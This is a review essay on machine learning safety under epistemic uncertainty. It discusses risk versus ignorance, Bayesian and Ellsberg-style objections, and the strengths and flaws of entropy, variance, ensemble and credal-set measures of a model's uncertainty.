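# Research on machine learning safety under epistemic uncertainty: open problems and priorities

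## Why count ignorance as a safety problem, and not only expected harm?

Machine learning builds software by fitting a model to examples instead of writing out its rules. Doctors, lenders and judges use such models in diagnosis, loan approval and sentencing, where a wrong output can badly damage someone's life. Research on machine learning safety tries to prevent that damage, usually by estimating how often a system fails and then reducing that rate. Research under epistemic uncertainty deals with failures whose rate nobody can estimate with confidence, or that nobody has thought of.

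Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more data, a better model or more study could in principle reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself and remains however much anyone learns. For example, uncertainty about whether a die is fair is epistemic, because one can find out by rolling it many times. Even if the die is known to be fair, the next roll is still uncertain, and that uncertainty is aleatoric.

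### The definition from engineering

Writers on safety have traditionally defined it as the inverse of risk. The philosopher Niklas Möller objected that this leaves out gaps in knowledge. In *Analysing Safety* (2005), he pointed out that every evaluation of risk in a system of people and machines is an estimate, and that estimates can be poor. In his doctoral thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), he argued that several standard principles of safety engineering make full sense only if engineers are reducing uncertainty as well as risk. In *Principles of engineering safety* (2008), Möller and Hansson collected 24 such principles from the engineering literature, sorted them into four categories, and analysed them using the same distinction between risk and uncertainty.

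Decision theory distinguishes decisions under risk, where a person knows the probabilities of the outcomes, as at a roulette table, from decisions under uncertainty, where she knows them only in part or not at all. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) illustrates why this matters to engineers with a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis puts the probability of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved, money that could save far more people elsewhere. Hansson argues that a good engineer keeps the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result could be disastrous if it is.

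Safety factors rest on similar reasoning. An engineer who designs a bridge to bear twice its maximum load is guarding against heavier loads and weaker materials than she foresaw, and she may have statistics for these. She is also guarding against a faulty theory of how the bridge fails, undiscovered failure mechanisms, and human error in the design. Hansson doubted that any calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself mistaken. Even where statistics exist, they tend to be sparse at the extremes. Test data on a material often fit two probability curves about equally well, but the curves give very different probabilities for the rare weak specimen that brings the structure down.

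Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, carried the definition over to machine learning. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, begins with a cost for each outcome. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold; a dropped video frame does not qualify, and a missed tumour does. Risk is the expected cost of harm. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and cost $c_i$, and the threshold is $\tau$, one can write it as

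$$\text{risk} = \sum_{i:\, c_i > \tau} p_i\, c_i .$$

Calculating expected harm requires the probabilities $p_i$. Epistemic uncertainty is a separate quantity that covers situations where a lack of knowledge leaves those probabilities missing or incomplete. Safety then means minimising both expected harm and epistemic uncertainty. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) describe this as minimising "the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected harms". For outcomes below the threshold, they ask only for less risk.

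Researchers disagree about where the threshold lies. Varshney and Alemzadeh exclude a biased advertisement that steers someone towards a worse-paid job, because the damage is delayed and hypothetical. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues, 2025) describes growing pressure to include the ways in which AI systems reinforce systemic harms. Some definitions also have no separate term for ignorance. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, so missing knowledge can matter only through the estimate of likelihood or the judgement of what is acceptable. Part of the disagreement is about what "risk" means. In *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles*, the risk analyst Terje Aven lists the equation of risk with expected value among the myths of his field, and someone who already uses "risk"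 in a wider sense has less need for a separate term for ignorance.

Varshney worked out machine learning counterparts for all four of Möller and Hansson's categories. Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when a builder keeps hydrogen out of an airship or a developer drops features that have no causal link to the outcome. Safety reserves add strength beyond the expected load, and correspond to training objectives that guard against a worst case. Safe fail means a system stays safe when it stops working as intended, like a train that halts when its driver falls asleep or a model that passes a case to a person instead of predicting. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as audits, operator training, posted warnings and public access to the data.

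### What ordinary training minimises

The standard recipe for training a model has the word "risk" in its name, and Varshney's complaint is that it delivers only that half of safety. A model is a function $h$ that takes features $x$, say a patient's test results, and returns a prediction $h(x)$ of a label $y$, say whether the patient has a disease. A loss function $L$ puts a number on each error, for instance the squared difference between prediction and label. Anyone who knew the joint probability density $f(x,y)$ of features and labels could compute the risk of the model,

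$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}[L(h(X),Y)] = \int\!\!\int L(h(x),y)\, f(x,y)\, dy\, dx ,$$

and choose the $h$ that makes it smallest. In practice nobody knows $f$. Developers have $m$ examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_m,y_m)$, and they minimise the average loss on those:

$$R^{\text{emp}}_m(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i),y_i).$$

This is empirical risk minimisation. A law of large numbers justifies it. If the examples are independent draws from $f$, then for suitably limited families of models, the average loss on the examples approaches the true risk as $m$ grows. When $m$ is small, developers restrict or penalise complicated models so that $h$ does not just memorise the examples.

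Varshney finds three gaps between this procedure and safety. One is that the training examples may come from a different distribution than the cases the system handles in use, a problem now generally called distribution shift. Statistical corrections exist, but they require some knowledge of how the two distributions differ, and sometimes nobody can find out what distribution the examples came from. Varshney and Alemzadeh encountered a version of this problem when Varshney's group built a model to predict which IBM employees would resign within six months. Some of the most predictive features reflected contracts that obliged people to stay for a fixed time after IBM bought their company. The pattern existed in the historical data but would have disappeared as the contracts ran out.

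A training set drawn from the right distribution can still contain no examples of some rare combinations of features. For those combinations, the output of $h$ depends entirely on its inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that come with the chosen family of models. The IBM records contained only one employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion. A model will produce a number for such a person as readily as for anyone else. The team sent cases of this kind to manual inspection.

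The last gap arises because a true risk is an average over infinitely many cases, while a real system meets finitely many. Suppose a diagnostic model errs 1% of the time. Over a million patients, it will make about 10,000 errors, give or take a hundred, so the average describes what happens very well. Over ten patients, it has an almost 10% chance of making at least one error, and if it does, the error rate for those patients is at least ten times the true rate. Varshney groups this gap with the epistemic uncertainties, which fits poorly with his own definition because someone who knew $f$ perfectly would face it too. The other two gaps are about ignorance, but this one is better read as an argument against relying on averages when there are few cases and high stakes.

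Another mismatch is between the loss function and the harm a mistake does to people. Squared error measures the distance between numbers, but the harm can depend on who the person is and what is at stake. In loan approval, the lender, the applicant and society at large would each define the loss differently.

Varshney observed that applications where errors do serious harm also tend to have high uncertainty. A web portal that chooses which news story to put on top can train on billions of examples, experiment freely and average over millions of clicks, and a bad choice hurts nobody. Diagnosis, sentencing and lending have fewer and less representative data, and errors hurt people. This pattern describes the applications of 2016, and the definition doesn't guarantee it, so developers can't rely on it to sort applications into those that need only risk minimisation and those that need more.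 A system that advised millions of people on their symptoms would operate at the scale of a news portal, but its errors could do as much harm as a clinic's.

### Why "minimise both" does not rank two models

Suppose that a certain harm has a severity of 100 units. Long experience has established that model A causes it in 1% of cases. Model B is newer, and its developers can say only that it causes the harm in between 0.1% and 1.5% of cases, with 0.8% as the midpoint. If we use that midpoint, the expected harm per case is 0.8 units for model B, compared with 1 unit for model A.

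| | Lowest | Midpoint | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

B has the lower average (0.8 against 1), but A has the lower worst case (1 against 1.5). Someone can therefore pick either without making an arithmetical mistake, depending on whether they go by the average or prepare for the worst case.

Under the engineering definition, making a system safer means reducing both risk and uncertainty. B has the lower risk if we use its midpoint, but A has the lower uncertainty, so the definition doesn't determine which is safer. It does settle easier cases, such as A against a model C with a well-established rate of 1.2%, since C has a higher risk and no less uncertainty. Comparing A with B requires a way to weigh uncertainty against risk. A simple one is to score each model by its midpoint plus $k$ times half the width of its range. A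 then scores 1 for any $k$, and B scores $0.8 + 0.7k$. B is safer by this measure until $k$ reaches $2/7$ (about 0.29), where the two are equal, and A is safer for any larger $k$. Setting $k$ to 0 gives the averaging rule, and setting it to 1 gives the worst-case rule.

Neither of Varshney's papers proposes a value for $k$ or a way to find one. Varshney and Alemzadeh say that uncertainty can be included explicitly in the objective, limited by a constraint, or handled through human procedures around the model. Using a constraint still requires weighing ignorance against expected harm, but makes the tradeoff less visible. A rule that no model may have a range wider than 1 in the table's units excludes B however good its average is, so whoever chose the 1 has decided how much expected harm to accept to avoid a given amount of ignorance.

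Neither rule accounts for the fact that further tests could narrow B's range, while more study will not change A's figure. If the tests showed that B's rate lies below 1%, B would be the better choice by either rule. Hansson made the general point that reducing uncertainty is, strictly speaking, an epistemic goal rather than a practical one, and that its practical value lies in the better decisions it allows afterwards. This part of the case for counting ignorance seems the hardest to deny, and it does not depend on any value of $k$.

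Over 1,000 cases, model A will cause about ten harms, give or take three, while model B will cause somewhere between about one and about fifteen. Running more cases averages out the luck of individual cases, but it does not pull model B's total towards eight per 1,000, because the same unknown rate applies to every case.

### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian would say that the puzzle about A and B is artificial. On the standard Bayesian view, a rational person's beliefs form a single probability function, which she revises as evidence comes in. She therefore has some probability distribution over B's possible rates. If its mean is 0.8%, then her probability that B causes harm in the next case is 0.8%, and the range of possible rates does not otherwise affect a single choice. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes how the statistician Leonard Savage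 gave this view its classic foundation by deriving both subjective probabilities and expected utility from axioms about preference. Varshney acknowledges that some decision theorists hold that probability can capture all uncertainty, but he keeps the distinction without arguing the point.

The Bayesian position is stronger than the lifeboat story suggests. Suppose the analysis gives the unsinkable ship a one-in-a-million chance of sinking on a voyage, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the ship sinks once in a hundred voyages. The overall chance of sinking is then about eleven in a million, ten of which come from the possible mistake. An analyst who includes that doubt may well find that the lifeboats are worth carrying, without needing a separate measure of ignorance. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) recommend something close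 to this for highly critical systems. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which the assessment before operation was badly wrong, and they argue that risk figures should include the chance of such errors more explicitly than they now do. A Bayesian can also treat fifty-fifty beliefs differently from one another because, as Hill's *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) notes, two beliefs with the same probability can differ in how well they would hold up against further observations.

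The reply goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. It is not clear where the figure of one chance in 1,000 would come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) raises the same worry about global temperature in 2080: if 0.75 is a reasonable degree of belief in a rise of more than four degrees, why not 0.75001?

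In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg turned Knight's distinction into a problem about choices. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of the same people would rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". In both choices they take the bet whose odds they know. Let $r$, $b$ and $y$ be the probabilities of the three colours. For someone who maximises expected winnings, the first preference requires $r > b$. The second requires $b + y > r + y$, and hence $b > r$. These can't both be true, so no single probability function can explain both choices.

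The fact that people choose this way does not make the choice rational, and some later experiments found the pattern less common than its fame suggests. According to the encyclopedia, Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people carry over a suspicion from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet usually has some advantage, and that a precise probability model can accommodate this suspicion. Defenders of the pattern represent belief by a set of probability functions instead of one, so that the probability of blue is anything from 0 to 2/3. But Steele (2007), in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*, found that such a set makes Ellsberg's choices permissible but does not, without some further element, explain why anyone should firmly prefer the known odds.

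If all we know about model B's rate is that it lies between 0.1% and 1.5%, the set of probabilities doesn't rank A and B, because some rates in that range favour A and others favour B. This differs from a tie. Lowering model A's rate slightly, to 0.99%, would break a tie in its favour, but it makes this choice no easier. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, a British Society for the Philosophy of Science essay, cautions that even if sets of probabilities describe ignorance better, it remains open which approach leads to better decisions.

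Ellsberg's urn is also a fairly tame case, because everyone knows that the marble will be red, blue or yellow. Hansson (2005) observed in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that a probability always belongs to a specified event. Someone who knows the chance of a power failure may not know what else can go wrong with the electrical system. A Bayesian can add an entry for "something not on the list", but there is very little evidence for its probability or severity, and those two numbers may dominate the total expected harm. The case for keeping ignorance separate seems strongest here, because an average that mixes a well-measured rate with a guess about unlisted events hides which part is the guess.

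[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The case for keeping ignorance separate is strongest here, because an average that mixes a well-measured rate with a guess about the unlisted conceals which part is the guess."]

Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* acknowledges that human minds are too limited to treat all decisions as decisions under uncertainty, so people have to reduce much of their uncertainty to probabilities or even to plain beliefs. But even a convinced Bayesian has a reason to report B's range next to its midpoint, since the midpoint alone does not show how much a further test could change the estimate.

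### Whose ignorance?

Varshney uses the term "epistemic uncertainty" for two conditions, either of which can occur without the other. The model's uncertainty is the information a learned system lacks about its inputs, its task or the world, and it is visible, if at all, in the system's outputs. The developers' uncertainty is what the people responsible for the system do not know about how it will behave.

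A model can make a confident prediction about a case its developers know little about. Many classifiers draw a boundary between two classes and assign more confidence to cases further from it. This is reasonable where training examples are dense. In a region without examples, as Varshney notes, the boundary's position may reflect only inductive bias, and distance from it means little. A patient unlike anyone in the training data may lie far from the boundary and receive a prediction with 99% confidence, and the developers, who have never seen the model handle such a patient, have no idea whether to believe it.

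A model can also be uncertain about individual outcomes while its developers know very well how it behaves. It may return 50% in many cases because the outcomes are close to coin flips, and its developers may have checked its calibration on thousands of similar cases. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency, so about 80% of the claims a well-calibrated model makes at 80% confidence turn out to be right. A model that was calibrated on past cases may not stay calibrated after a distribution shift.

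A common way to detect a model's uncertainty is to train an ensemble, several models for the same task, and treat their disagreement as a sign of missing knowledge. Formulas that split a prediction's uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts build on the same idea. But models trained on the same records can all learn the same misleading pattern and agree on it. In the IBM project, the models in an ensemble might well have all agreed about the employees with retention contracts. The team had insisted on decision rules that people could read, and they found the problem by reading them. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that an explanation fitted afterwards to an opaque model does not give the same assurance, because it is not the rule that produces the predictions.

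Some engineering failures involve only the developers' ignorance, because the product, such as an air bag, has no confidence to report. Before air bags became common in cars around 1990, engineers tested them in crashes with dummies representing people of many body weights, including infants and pregnant women, and adjusted the design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) recounts that the air bags still caused a considerable number of injuries, most of them minor, and that engineers reduced these only by studying real accidents. Users add to the difficulty. Hansson mentions drivers who drove faster or braked later once their cars had better brakes, and no designer could have assigned a meaningful probability to that reaction beforehand.

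Model B's range, from 0.1% to 1.5%, reflects its developers' uncertainty. The range would be just as wide even if B attached 99.9% confidence to every prediction.

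## Can epistemic uncertainty be measured?

A diagnostic model can give a patient a 50% chance of having a disease whether its training data contained thousands of similar patients, half of them ill, or no similar patients. To distinguish these cases, most attempts to measure epistemic uncertainty replace the single probability with a range of possible probabilities and look at how widely they spread. The spread measures the model's uncertainty, but it helps developers only to the extent that it is wide where the model makes mistakes.

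### Second-order distributions

Suppose an unknown fraction $\theta^*$ of patients with a given set of test results has the disease. A model that outputs one estimate $\theta$ gives a first-order distribution, which states how likely each outcome is. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) treats a single output distribution as a claim to know the probabilities exactly, so it assigns such a model zero epistemic uncertainty by construction.

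A second-order distribution $Q$ assigns probability to the possible values of $\theta$. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) treats $Q$ as the learner's state of knowledge about one case. The more tightly $Q$ concentrates around one value, the less epistemic uncertainty there is about $\theta^*$, even if that value is 50%.

In principle, $Q$ comes from Bayesian inference, which starts with a distribution over the model's parameters, updates it on the data, and uses the parameters that remain plausible to make predictions. Nobody can do this exactly for a large neural network, so practitioners approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off. A deep ensemble is several copies of a network trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Wimmer and colleagues note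 that such ensembles usually have only five to ten members because each copy requires a full training run.

### Splitting the total

The standard formula uses entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $\theta$, it is

$$h(\theta) = -\theta\log_2\theta - (1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta),$$

which is 1 bit at $\theta = 0.5$ and falls to 0 as $\theta$ approaches 0 or 1. If we knew $\theta^*$, the only uncertainty left would be chance, and $h(\theta^*)$ would measure it. Since we don't, the formula averages $h$ over $Q$ and takes the result as the aleatoric part. For an ensemble of $M$ models with predictions $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ and average $\bar\theta$,

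$$\underbrace{h(\bar\theta)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h(\theta_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{h(\bar\theta)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h(\theta_m)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The last term is the mutual information between the outcome and $\theta$, which is how much we should expect to learn about $\theta$ from observing one outcome. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all the models make the same prediction.

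For numerical predictions, such as a blood pressure, the usual choice is variance. In the form that Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, give, each parameter setting $\theta$ predicts a mean and a noise level for the quantity $\hat y$, and

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\operatorname{Var}(\hat y\mid\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[\hat y\mid\theta])}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

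The aleatoric part is the average noise the models predict, and the epistemic part is how much their means differ. The same split works for a yes-or-no outcome, where the aleatoric part is the average of $\theta(1-\theta)$ and the epistemic part is the variance of $\theta$.

Here are three ensembles of two models each, with the entropies in bits:

| Predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic, by variance |
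| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

The first two ensembles have the same average prediction and the same total uncertainty. In the first, two fairly confident models make opposite predictions, so more than half of the total is epistemic. In the second, both models predict a probability of 50%, so none of it is.

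The third case is the dangerous one. If the patient is healthy, both models are badly wrong, yet the epistemic part is zero and the total is close to zero. Both formulas measure only differences between predictions, so they can't detect an error that all the models share. If developers send patients to a doctor only when one of these figures is high, they won't send this patient.

### Properties the entropy formula lacks

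Wimmer and colleagues listed properties that measures of uncertainty should have and checked the entropy formula against them. One property is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when $Q$ is uniform, the usual way to represent complete ignorance. The formula lacks this property. When $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the epistemic part is only about 0.28 bits, roughly half the value for the first ensemble in the table. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when $Q$ puts half its weight on $\theta = 0$ and half on $\theta = 1$. Wimmer and colleagues find this odd because a learner with that $Q$ already knows a lot. It knows that the outcome is certain, just not which outcome it is.

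This objection is weaker than it looks. Mutual information measures how much one more outcome would reveal, and in the half-and-half case one outcome reveals everything. Another property on the list is that epistemic uncertainty should rise, or in a weaker version at least not fall, when $Q$ is spread out further around the same average. The half-and-half distribution is the uniform one spread out in this way, so no measure can satisfy the strict version and also give the uniform distribution the highest score.

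Their criticism of the aleatoric part is harder to answer. Under a uniform $Q$, the learner can infer only that the true aleatoric uncertainty lies between 0 and 1 bit. The formula gives 0.72 bits, which is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. It therefore attributes 72% of the total uncertainty to chance even when the learner is completely ignorant. A developer who reads the aleatoric share as the part that no further study could remove might stop collecting data where it would help most.

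A related problem is that total uncertainty depends on $Q$ only through the average prediction, so a model with no relevant data and a model with excellent data about a fair coin both get 1 bit.

### Several quantities under two names

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the inconsistent meanings of the two terms rather than the mathematical properties of the measures. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the entropy that would remain in a model's predictions after infinite data, the randomness in the process that produced the training data, the randomness in the test data, and the average entropy in the formula. They have used "epistemic" for the reduction in predictive entropy that infinite data would bring, the entropy of the model's parameters, and mutual information. These quantities can be equal in special cases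 but generally differ.

On their account, mutual information is at best an estimate of how much uncertainty infinite data would remove. The estimate in effect relies on the model to simulate its own future data, which a model trained on little data does badly. They tested it in very simple settings, where exact Bayesian updating was possible and infinite data was certain to reveal the true process. They used 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 data points and averaged over 50 random seeds. The estimate could be far off. Its error shrank as data accumulated, so it was least reliable with little data, when the model had the most left to learn.

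Mutual information still did better than total entropy at choosing which example to label next. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that this is because it estimates how much the next observation will reveal about the parameters better than it estimates how all future observations would change the predictions. Success at choosing data is therefore weak evidence that mutual information measures how much the model has left to learn.

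"More data" is ambiguous, as Young (2026) shows with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Inputs are either 0 or 1, and every training example has input 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. At input 1, every label equals the same hidden bit, which was set by a coin flip. The label at input 1 is therefore uncertain by one bit, and all of that uncertainty is epistemic, because anyone who knew the hidden bit would have none. A single example at input 1 would remove the uncertainty, but no number of examples at input 0 would reduce it, because they carry no information about the hidden bit.

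This uncertainty is aleatoric under the common textbook definition, which counts uncertainty as epistemic only if it vanishes with more training data, but epistemic when measured by mutual information. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both criteria. The definition used here avoids the contradiction because it allows for other kinds of data and study, but some of a company's ignorance will still never shrink if it keeps collecting the same kind of records. If a small fraction of new examples does come from the missing region, the number of new examples needed is inversely proportional to that fraction.

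Young also considers ensembles whose members learn from many such problems until each gives the best available prediction. At input 1, they all output 0.5, so their disagreement is zero, as in the second row of the table, although the uncertainty is entirely epistemic. For networks that instead fit one dataset exactly, Young finds that disagreement depends on the scale of the random starting weights, which developers choose. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its example is deliberately extreme. But the example means that two predictions of 0.5 do not show whether a case is a known coin flip or the models have no information about it.

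### Errors counted as noise

Jiménez and colleagues examine why a trained model can differ from the truth. The true relation may lie outside the family of models. Limited data and regularisation (penalties on complicated models and similar restraints) may also pull every model away from the truth in the same direction. Both of these errors are bias, and the variance formula has no term for them. A different data sample or different starting weights would also have produced a different model, and distribution shift can add further error.

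Bias doesn't simply drop out of the calculation, however. Suppose a network learns to predict both a mean $\hat f(x)$ and a noise level $\hat\sigma^2(x)$, while the true mean is $f(x)$ and the true noise is $\sigma^2(x)$. Drawing on earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, Jiménez and colleagues show that the expected noise estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(x)] = \sigma^2(x) + \bigl(f(x)-\hat f(x)\bigr)^2 .$$

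If the true value is always 0.8 and the network predicts 0.2, the noise estimate will be 0.36 even though there is no noise, so the network's mistake counts as aleatoric uncertainty.

They demonstrate this on an artificial problem with a single input $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,x^4).$$

Below about $x = 0.4$, the true curve swings sharply and the data have almost no noise. Above that, the curve is smooth and the data are noisy. A good measure should therefore show mostly epistemic uncertainty on the left and mostly aleatoric uncertainty on the right. On the left, a deep ensemble missed the true curve, greatly overestimated the noise, and gave a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty. With more data, that estimate fell further, but the error persisted.

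Their other point concerns the variance itself. Members of a deep ensemble all train on the same dataset, so their disagreement can reflect different starting weights but not the luck of having drawn that particular dataset. To measure both, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 fresh datasets from the known process and trained 10 networks on each. The variance across all 200 networks served as a reference. These are the average epistemic variances for the reference and for six common methods, by number of training examples:

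| Method | 100 examples | 500 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

With 100 examples, the deep ensemble captured about a sixth of the reference variance. A bootstrap ensemble, which trains each member on a random resample of the data, should in theory capture some of the missing part, but it did no better. The last three methods approximate Bayesian inference in different ways, and with 100 examples all three gave values above the reference, two of them by a factor of 50 or more. Jiménez and colleagues write that every method fell below the reference, which their own figures contradict. They do acknowledge that the Bayesian methods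 gave higher values when data was scarce, which they attribute to a failure to learn the function.

They advise developers of safety-critical systems to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds. This seems right for ensembles but could mislead for the Laplace approximation, since an estimate a hundred times too high is not a lower bound. They also advise measuring bias separately on held-out data. With 100 examples, the deep ensemble's average bias was 0.147, larger than the standard deviation of about 0.08 that corresponds to an epistemic variance of 0.007. Even the reference leaves out this bias, because it too measures only how much the networks vary.

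One artificial curve can't show how large these errors are in practice. Jiménez and colleagues also divided a large real dataset into 100 separate parts of 12,067 observations, trained five networks on each, and found the same kinds of error. The formula for the noise estimate also applies to any network that learns its mean and noise together in this way.

### Why the measured value falls as models grow

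Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) described an "epistemic uncertainty hole", in which measured epistemic uncertainty becomes small as networks get larger, even when there is little training data. Kirsch (2025) proposed that a large network already behaves like an ensemble, averaging many predictors internally. Averages differ less than individual predictors do, so the members of an ensemble of large networks disagree less. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that Kirsch's experiments with ensembles of ensembles and with wider networks fit this explanation.

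In September 2026, Christensen and colleagues added a cause that lies in the entropy formula itself and arises because an ensemble has a finite number of members. With five models and two classes, for example, the models can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2 if every model is completely certain. The aleatoric part is then zero, and the epistemic part must be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. Any total uncertainty between these values requires at least one model to be unsure, which adds aleatoric uncertainty.

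This matters most when the models are confident. Suppose four models give a disease a probability of 0 and a fifth gives it 0.1. The average is 0.02 and the total uncertainty is 0.14 bits, of which 0.09 are aleatoric and 0.05 epistemic. The epistemic share is about a third, the largest possible for five predictions with this total. With fifty models, 49 could give a probability of 0 and one could give 1. The average and the total would be the same, but all of the uncertainty would be epistemic. The largest possible share for five models falls as they become more confident.

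A finite ensemble of $N$ models cannot reach some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric part of these combinations is always at most $\log(2)/N$, or $1/N$ bits, which is 0.2 bits for five models and 0.1 for ten. This bound does not cap epistemic uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues proved the exact shape of the unreachable region for two classes. For more than two classes, the shape is a conjecture that their simulations support.

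They then trained image classifiers of four sizes, from 4 to 41 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and MNIST (handwritten digits). In each dataset they set aside three of the ten classes as unfamiliar inputs. The predictions stayed within the computed boundary. As the networks grew, both parts of the uncertainty fell, and the epistemic share of the total dropped to about 20% in the largest ones. Adding members to the ensemble raised the share, partly because small ensembles underestimate epistemic uncertainty on average. After they adjusted for this, the average epistemic value changed little with the number of members.

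A falling value is not in itself a fault, since the larger networks were more accurate and so had less to be uncertain about. They were also better at detecting the unfamiliar classes. But the aleatoric part often detected those classes better than the epistemic part did, which is the reverse of what the names suggest. The results also make it risky to reuse a fixed threshold across models. If a hospital refers every case with more than 0.1 bits of epistemic uncertainty to a doctor, switching to a larger model could reduce referrals for reasons partly related to ensemble size. The experiments do not show how far the share falls in networks larger than 41 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

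Christensen and colleagues say that their limit is only one cause of the decline. Adding ensemble members would ease that limit but, if Kirsch is also right, would not restore disagreement that each network has already averaged away.

### What the alternatives repair

One reply is to keep second-order distributions and replace entropy with variance. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale and colleagues, 2024) treats each label as a yes-or-no outcome and splits its variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) adopts the same measure and says that it avoids the faults Wimmer and colleagues found.

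Label-wise variance avoids one of these problems. Wimmer and colleagues want epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when $Q$ shifts without changing its spread. Under the entropy formula, predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.03 bits, while 0.8 and 1.0 give 0.11. The variance is 0.01 for both pairs. But label-wise variance is not highest under complete ignorance either, since a uniform $Q$ has a variance of 1/12 and a $Q$ split evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/4. The total uncertainty is $\bar\theta(1-\bar\theta)$, which still depends only on the average prediction. And because label-wise variance measures disagreement between predictions, it cannot detect errors they share.

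A more radical reply is to replace $Q$ with a credal set, an unweighted set of probabilities like those that defenders of Ellsberg's choices use. The interval from 0 to 1 represents complete ignorance about a disease, and the single point 0.5 represents the flip of a coin known to be fair. This answers the complaint that a uniform $Q$ is the same whether the learner knows nothing or knows that every value of $\theta$ is equally likely. If the width of the interval measures epistemic uncertainty, complete ignorance also gets the highest score.

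*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) builds neural networks using random sets, which can assign probability to a group of outcomes as well as to single ones. If a die with faces 1 and 2 covered lands on one of them, an observer can report only "1 or 2" and has no basis for dividing the probability between them. Similarly, a random-set network can put 0.6 on "cat", 0.1 on "dog" and 0.3 on "cat or dog". The probability of a cat then lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and the width of that range, 0.3, measures epistemic uncertainty.

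Even ten classes allow 1,013 sets of two or more, so the network has to use a selection. One of Manchingal's CIFAR-10 experiments used 20. Manchingal reports better robustness and detection of unfamiliar inputs than traditional approaches, though these are the developer's own tests. Jiménez and colleagues add that sets are harder to compute with and fit less directly into standard training. Sets also don't resolve their objection about bias, because the network learns its intervals from the same data as everything else, and a misleading pattern in that data can produce a narrow interval around a wrong answer.

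Bickford Smith and colleagues propose deriving the measure of uncertainty from the decision being made. They define uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the action that is best by her own beliefs. This loss is entropy if she has to report a probability and the penalty is logarithmic, and variance if she has to name a number and the penalty is the squared error.

Other losses give other measures of uncertainty. Suppose that missing a disease has a loss of 20 and treating a healthy patient has a loss of 1. If the probability of disease is $p$, the best action has an expected loss of $\min(20p,\,1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is about 5%. A patient with a 5% probability of disease is then a more uncertain case than one with a 50% probability, because treating the second patient is clearly right. The choice between entropy and variance is therefore not arbitrary, as long as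 people can agree on the loss. Which uncertainty counts as reducible also depends on what data the developers would go on to collect, so the approach can accommodate Young's example.

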